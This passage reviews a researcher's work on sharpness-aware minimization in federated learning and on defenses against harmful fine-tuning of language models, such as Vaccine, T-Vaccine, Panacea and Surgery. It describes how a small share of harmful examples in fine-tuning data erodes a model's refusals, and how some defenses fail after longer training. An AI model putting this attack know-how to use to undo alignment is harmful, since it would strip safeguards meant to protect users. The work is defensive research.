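Like FedSAM, which Zhe Qu and colleagues published in 2022, FedSpeed has each device search for a flat region of its own loss. But the server needs a flat region of the average loss. If the devices' best points are far apart, each device can find a flat region of its own loss while the average loss is steep between those regions.

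*Dynamic Regularized Sharpness Aware Minimization in Federated Learning* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies SAM to the average loss. This is difficult because the worst perturbation for the average loss points along the average gradient, which no device can compute from its own data. Yan Sun was again the first author, and the paper was an oral presentation at ICML.

Like Shen's 2017 algorithm GSOS, their method, FedSMOO, uses separate copies of variables that must agree in the end. Each device has its own copy of the weights w and the perturbation s. FedSMOO applies the same kind of correction to the weights as FedDyn and FedSpeed. To compute its perturbation, each device combines its own gradient, the server's latest s and a running record of past differences between its perturbation and the server's, then scales the result to length r. It takes its second gradient at the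 perturbed weights. At the end of the round, the server combines the devices' perturbations into a new s and sends it out with the weights.

In the published derivation of FedSMOO, the squared distance between a device's perturbation and s oddly enters a maximization with a plus sign, so a larger distance raises the objective. A penalty would need a minus sign. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the formulas against the released code. Sun and colleagues measure agreement between the devices' weights, which doesn't settle how closely the perturbations match.

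The table gives test accuracy after 800 rounds with 100 devices, 10% of which took part in each round. MoFedSAM is FedSAM with momentum.

| Method | CIFAR-10, mildly uneven | CIFAR-10, very uneven | CIFAR-10, three classes per device | CIFAR-100, mildly uneven | CIFAR-100, very uneven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 79.52% | 76.00% | 74.08% | 46.35% | 42.64% |
| FedSAM | 80.10% | 76.86% | 75.51% | 47.51% | 43.43% |
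| FedDyn | 83.22% | 78.08% | 77.63% | 50.82% | 42.50% |
| MoFedSAM | 84.13% | 78.71% | 79.57% | 54.38% | 44.85% |
| FedSMOO | 84.55% | 80.82% | 81.58% | 53.92% | 46.48% |

FedSMOO beats the other methods in every test except the mildly uneven split of CIFAR-100, and its lead over MoFedSAM is larger when the devices' data differ more. The most informative comparison is with FedDyn, which corrects the weights in a similar way but has no perturbation. On CIFAR-10, FedSMOO's lead over FedDyn grows from 1.3 points on the mildly uneven split to 4.0 points with three classes per device. FedSAM, which adds a separate perturbation on each device to FedAvg, gains only 0.6 to 1.4 points over FedAvg. This fits the argument for a shared perturbation. But FedSMOO used a perturbation setting of 0.1, while FedSAM and MoFedSAM used 0.01, so part of the difference may come from the size of the perturbation.

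FedSMOO's final model was also flatter than FedSAM's, with a largest curvature of 107 compared with 177 on the very uneven CIFAR-10 split. FedSMOO also corrects drift, so its higher accuracy may not come from the flatness.

On CIFAR-10 with three classes per device, FedSMOO reached 74% accuracy in 194 rounds, compared with 424 for FedDyn and 723 for FedAvg. But it sends twice as much data per round, because it sends the perturbation along with the weights. In total, FedSMOO needed 53% of FedAvg's traffic and FedDyn needed 59%, so the saving over FedDyn is modest.

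Sun and colleagues prove a 1/T convergence rate for FedSMOO too, without assuming a limit on how much the devices' gradients differ. Their argument that the devices end up agreeing uses a condition that holds when each device solves its local problem exactly. Three months earlier, the FedSpeed paper had called this kind of assumption "harsh" and avoided it by letting K grow.

### Without a server, and with adaptive steps

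A central server can be a bottleneck or a privacy risk. In decentralized federated learning, devices average their weights only with their neighbors in a network. In *Improving the Model Consistency of Decentralized Federated Learning*, also published at ICML 2023, Shi, Shen and colleagues found that this leads to a sharper loss landscape than averaging through a server. Their method, DFedSAM, runs SAM on each device before the averaging. A second version repeats the averaging several times per round, which brings the devices' weights closer together but uses more communication.

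*AdaSAM* (2023), by Hao Sun (not Yan Sun), Shen and colleagues, returned to the subject of the 2019 Adam paper. AdaSAM computes the gradient at the perturbed point and passes it to an Adam-style update. Others had already trained large networks this way, but without a convergence proof. The proof is difficult because the same batch of data determines the perturbation, the gradient and the step size. Sun and colleagues get around part of this difficulty by replacing the current step sizes in the analysis with the previous round's, which don't depend on the current batch, and bounding the difference.

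AdaSAM keeps AMSGrad's rule of dividing by the largest running average so far, because a SAM version of Adam fails on the same example that Adam does. The squared gradient then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(bT), where b is the batch size and T is the number of steps, so doubling the batch halves the steps needed to reach a given value. In fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa, AdaSAM did best on six of the eight tasks in GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. The journal version appeared in *Neural Networks* in 2024.

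The convergence rates for Sparse SAM, FedSpeed, FedSMOO and AdaSAM all require a perturbation that shrinks toward zero as training gets longer, and SAM with no perturbation is ordinary training. But the image experiments used a perturbation of fixed size. The theorems therefore show that a small enough perturbation doesn't prevent convergence, while the evidence that perturbation improves the model comes from the test accuracies.

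## How Li Shen came to work on harmful fine-tuning of language models

Tiansheng Huang, the former intern who co-wrote FedSpeed, connects Shen's federated learning research to their safety work. Huang studied for a master's degree at South China University of Technology from 2019 to 2022 under the computer scientist Weiwei Lin. According to Huang's CV, they interned twice at JD Explore Academy with Shen as adviser, in the summer of 2021 and from March to June 2022. In August 2022, Huang started a doctorate at Georgia Tech under Ling Liu.

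Both internships were about personalized federated learning, in which each device ends up with its own version of a model, and neither involved language models. In the first, Huang developed sparse models, with most weights set to zero, so that each device trains only part of a larger shared network. In the second, they combined a sparse part with a low-rank part (a large matrix that is the product of two thin ones) and fitted the two with a proximal algorithm, the type of algorithm Shen's 2017 papers were about. Huang's homepage lists two papers from 2022 and 2023 that Huang, Lin and Shen wrote together, before any of their joint papers on safety.

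At Georgia Tech, Huang moved into security, and a 2023 paper with Ling Liu presents a way to defend federated learning against backdoors, hidden behaviors that a malicious participant plants in the shared model. In 2024, Huang, Sihao Hu and Ling Liu published Vaccine, one of the first defenses against harmful fine-tuning. That October, Shen began publishing papers on the same problem with Huang and Lin.

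Huang's list includes no paper by both Shen and Ling Liu, so the evidence supports a connection through Huang rather than a direct collaboration. Shen also had some security experience of their own. They co-wrote a paper for the 2023 computer-vision conference ICCV that uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to train backdoors out of a model.

### The threat

In the standard experiment on harmful fine-tuning, researchers first align the model by training it on harmful prompts paired with refusals. They then fine-tune it on the customer's examples, a fixed share of which pair harmful prompts with compliant answers. The customer may have added these on purpose or may not know they are there. The company controls the training, but researchers usually assume it can't tell the harmful examples from the others.

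Researchers then measure the model's harmful score, which is the share of its answers to malicious test prompts that a classifier judges unsafe, and its fine-tuning accuracy, which is how well it does the customer's task. A defense needs to lower the harmful score without lowering the accuracy, because a model that answers nothing is safe but useless to the customer.

A small share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data can make a language model much more harmful. In *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), Guozhi Liu, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples, mostly movie-review sentences to label as positive or negative. The model's harmful score was 1% with no harmful examples, 31% when a tenth of the examples were harmful, and 72% when a fifth were.

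A defense can act during alignment, during the customer's fine-tuning or afterwards. A company applies an alignment-stage defense once, whereas the other two kinds add work for every customer. But an alignment-stage defense has to withstand data that nobody has seen yet.

### Vaccine and T-Vaccine

Vaccine acts during alignment. Huang's explanation for the loss of refusals was that harmful examples shift the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Vaccine therefore trains the model to refuse even when something disturbs its activations. Write L for the loss on the refusals and a₁, …, aₙ for the activations of the n layers. In a first pass, Vaccine computes a perturbation for each layer i:

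eᵢ = r ∇L(aᵢ) / ‖∇L(a₁, …, aₙ)‖.

Here ∇L(aᵢ) is the gradient with respect to that layer's activations, and the denominator is the length of the vector formed by joining all the layers' gradients. In a second pass, Vaccine adds each eᵢ to its layer's activations, computes the gradient with respect to the weights and uses it to update them.

Vaccine's formula matches SAM's, except that it perturbs the activations instead of the weights. This comparison is inferred from the formulas and doesn't show that Vaccine came from SAM, although Huang had already worked on FedSpeed, which uses the same two-pass step.

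Guozhi Liu and colleagues, with Huang, Lin and Shen among them, looked for the layers where the perturbation helps. When they perturbed roughly the first 20 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, the harmful score was 14.60%. When they perturbed all 32, as Vaccine does, it was 23.75%. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful data, which suggested a way to choose layers without trying every combination. Their method, T-Vaccine, works as follows:

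1. At intervals, it measures the length of each layer's gradient on a batch of harmful examples and gives each layer a probability in proportion to that length.
2. At every step, it draws eight layers with these probabilities and freezes the rest.
3. It runs Vaccine's two passes on the eight layers only.

The denominator now covers eight layers instead of 32, so the same r perturbs each chosen layer more. If all the gradients had equal length, Vaccine would perturb each layer by r/√32, or 0.18r, and T-Vaccine would perturb each chosen layer by r/√8, or 0.35r.

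When 10% of the data was harmful, T-Vaccine's harmful score was 14.97%. Its average harmful score across five proportions of harmful data, from zero to 40%, was 19.76%, compared with 27.95% for Vaccine and 39.49% for ordinary alignment. Its accuracy was 91.96%, about half a point above Vaccine's and 2.5 points below ordinary alignment's. When 40% of the data was harmful, the model trained with T-Vaccine still gave unsafe answers to 48% of the test prompts.

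T-Vaccine both trains and perturbs fewer layers than Vaccine, and the main comparison doesn't separate these effects. The test with the first 20 layers is better evidence that too much perturbation hurts. The number of layers drawn at each step matters little above a minimum. The harmful score was 20.36% with five layers but stayed between 14% and 16% with eight to 17.

Freezing most of the layers also saves memory, since training doesn't have to store their gradients. Peak memory use fell from 34.25 to 23.45 gigabytes, which just fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card.

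The idea resembles Sparse SAM, Shen's 2022 method for perturbing only some of a network's weights. That connection is again an inference, but Liu and colleagues cite research on sparse training to justify using gradient length to judge a layer's importance. Huang's first internship was also on sparse training.

### Panacea and repair after the attack

*Panacea* starts from a weakness in the alignment-stage defenses. Wang and colleagues took models with ordinary alignment, with Vaccine, and with RepNoise, a defense that scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful material, and fine-tuned them on data that was 10% harmful. The defended models were more resistant at first, but after enough training steps they also learned to comply with harmful requests.

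Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), another group that included Shen, found much the same in *CTRAP*. They tested two defenses that try to erase harmful knowledge by fine-tuning the defended models on purely harmful data. After about 400 steps, the loss on harmful data was close to that of an undefended model. They then proposed training the model so that later harmful fine-tuning makes it collapse into repeating a single word.

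Wang and colleagues instead let the fine-tuning happen and repair the model afterwards. They first tried adding random noise to the weights. This lowered the harmful score, but enough noise to make a large difference also ruined the model's accuracy. *Panacea* therefore looks for a better direction than a random one. Write U(w) for the loss on the customer's data and H(w) for the loss on a separate set of harmful examples. A high H means that the model is bad at giving harmful answers. Panacea solves

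max over w of [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ r of λ(H(w + e) − H(w)) − U(w) ],

where λ sets how much the harmful loss counts. The inner problem has the approximate solution

e = r ∇H(w) / ‖∇H(w)‖.

The outer problem then gives the update

w ← w + η[ λ(∇H(w + e) − ∇H(w)) − ∇U(w) ],

where η is the learning rate. After the last step, Panacea adds the most recent e to the weights, and the customer gets w + e. Each training step requires three gradients instead of one.

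The formula for e is SAM's with the harmful loss in place of the ordinary one, but Panacea uses it for the opposite purpose. This too is an inference from the mathematics. SAM steers the weights toward flat regions and discards e after each step, whereas Panacea steers them toward points where a perturbation raises the harmful loss as much as possible, and keeps the last e. To a first approximation the rise is r‖∇H(w)‖, so Panacea's training leads toward weights where the harmful loss is steep and a small final perturbation can raise it a lot.

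Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B with grade-school math problems as the customer's task. The scores are percentages, and lower is better.

| Share of harmful data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Antidote | Panacea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 45.8 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| 15% | 56.2 | 40.3 | 32.7 | 29.1 |
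| 20% | 67.0 | 55.2 | 35.3 | 34.8 |
| Mean | 40.3 | 27.8 | 22.3 | 19.1 |

Panacea is clearly better than Vaccine. Its lead over Antidote is smaller and almost disappears at 20%. Antidote is an earlier method by Huang, Ling Liu and others that repairs a model by removing harmful weights. Mean accuracy was 16.2% for Panacea and 15.8% for ordinary alignment.

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the final push, in which Wang and colleagues add e. With 10% harmful data, this lowered the model's score from 44.3% to 20.1%. The training itself had barely helped, since ordinary alignment scored 45.8%. The push lowered the score by 24 points for movie reviews, but by only 10 for sorting news articles and 4 for following general instructions.

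The objective does not directly protect the customer's task from the push, because it keeps U low at w, but the customer gets w + e. In most of the tests the push did little harm, and the largest loss in the comparison of tasks was 2.7 points, on the news articles. However, raising λ tenfold cut accuracy from 16.7% to 8.7% while bringing the harmful score down to 5.3%.

The perturbations also show where each model is most sensitive. In Llama2-7B they were largest in the early layers, which fits T-Vaccine's finding that the last ten layers matter little. In Qwen2-7B they were largest in the final layers, so a rule such as "perturb the first 20 layers" would not work for both models. T-Vaccine avoids this by measuring each model's gradients.

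Wang and colleagues note that an earlier method, Security Vectors, uses a similar idea. Security Vectors trains a removable harmful component before fine-tuning, while Panacea finds its perturbation during fine-tuning.

### Defenses that act during fine-tuning

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, worked without Huang and took a different approach. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler gives each uploaded example a weight and trains on the weighted examples together with a set of refusals. An example's weight falls when its loss is above the weighted average and rises when its loss is below it. Complying with harmful prompts conflicts with the refusals, so the harmful examples keep a high loss and gradually stop affecting training. The mean harmful score was 1.34%, compared with 10.94% for Booster, an alignment-stage defense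 by Huang and Ling Liu, and 33.58% for ordinary alignment. Even with 90% harmful data, the scheduler's score was 1.5%. The method needs no harmful examples of its own. It also weakens the assumption that companies can't separate harmful data from the rest, because training mostly separated them in these tests.

*Surgery* (2026), by Guozhi Liu, Lin and colleagues, including Huang and Shen, presents a defense based on attention sinks. A language model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words it draws on, often put much of their attention on one token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For each head, Surgery measures the sink's strength on harmful answers and subtracts its strength on refusals. Heads with a positive difference became more common as the share of harmful data rose, so Surgery adds a penalty for positive differences to the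 fine-tuning loss. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the mean harmful score was 8.42%, compared with 13.88% for Lisa, the best of the six rival defenses, and about 23% with no defense. Accuracy was within half a point of Lisa's. Surgery took three extra minutes on a run of about 11 minutes.

Lisa, also by Huang and Ling Liu, clearly builds on earlier work in federated learning. It alternates between training on the customer's data and training on refusals, and uses a proximal term like FedSpeed's to keep the weights from moving too far at each switch.

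Huang, Lin and Shen also worked together on *Pharmacist* (2025), which selects the most useful part of the alignment data, making alignment about 2.5 times faster.

### Outside comparisons

Other groups have tested Vaccine more often than Shen's own defenses, and it has done poorly in their tests. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on four tasks, and Vaccine's mean harmful score was 40.86%, worse than the 33.57% for ordinary alignment. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), which uses the newer Qwen2.5-7B, Vaccine scored 62.80% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 68.95%.

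Shen's own papers also show this weakness on one task. When the customer's data consists of general instructions, Vaccine does worse than no defense in *Antibody*, *Panacea*, and the Bayesian Data Scheduler paper, so the weakness isn't just the result of one rival's settings.

During alignment, Antibody searches for weights where the harmful loss is flat, so that harmful examples produce small gradients and the model learns little from them. Panacea, by contrast, aims for a steep harmful loss. Both approaches can work because Antibody prepares the model for a later attack, while Panacea reverses one that has already happened.

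There is less evidence on Shen's defenses, but it is better. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for this type of attack, successfully replicated T-Vaccine. With 10% harmful data, the replication had a harmful score of 7%, lower than the 14.97% above, and an accuracy of 91.2%. *SLDR* (2026) uses Panacea as a baseline and reports a mean harmful score of 5.20% for it, though the score was 37.90% in one setting. The mean is much lower than the 19.1% in Panacea's own tests, but the two papers used different classifiers and learning rates, so the difference doesn't show that Panacea has improved.

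Tests by other researchers have broken defenses of this kind. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a defense built for one stage rarely stops attacks from another.

### Who is responsible

In *Panacea*, Wang and colleagues, including Shen, hold service providers responsible for the harmful outputs of the models they fine-tune, and add that customers often don't know their data contains anything harmful. *Surgery*, which Shen also co-authored, goes further and places "complete responsibility for ensuring safety on the service provider", adding that failure could lead to legal liability. The papers have nine and seven authors, so Shen has put their name to these positions but might word them differently. *Panacea* is the better guide to Shen's views because Shen is its corresponding author.

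This view fits the technical work. Panacea, the Bayesian Data Scheduler and Surgery all change the fine-tuning run, so they only work if the company doing the training chooses to use them. They offer no protection when someone downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes them privately. T-Vaccine and CTRAP could still help in that case, because their protection is already in the weights.
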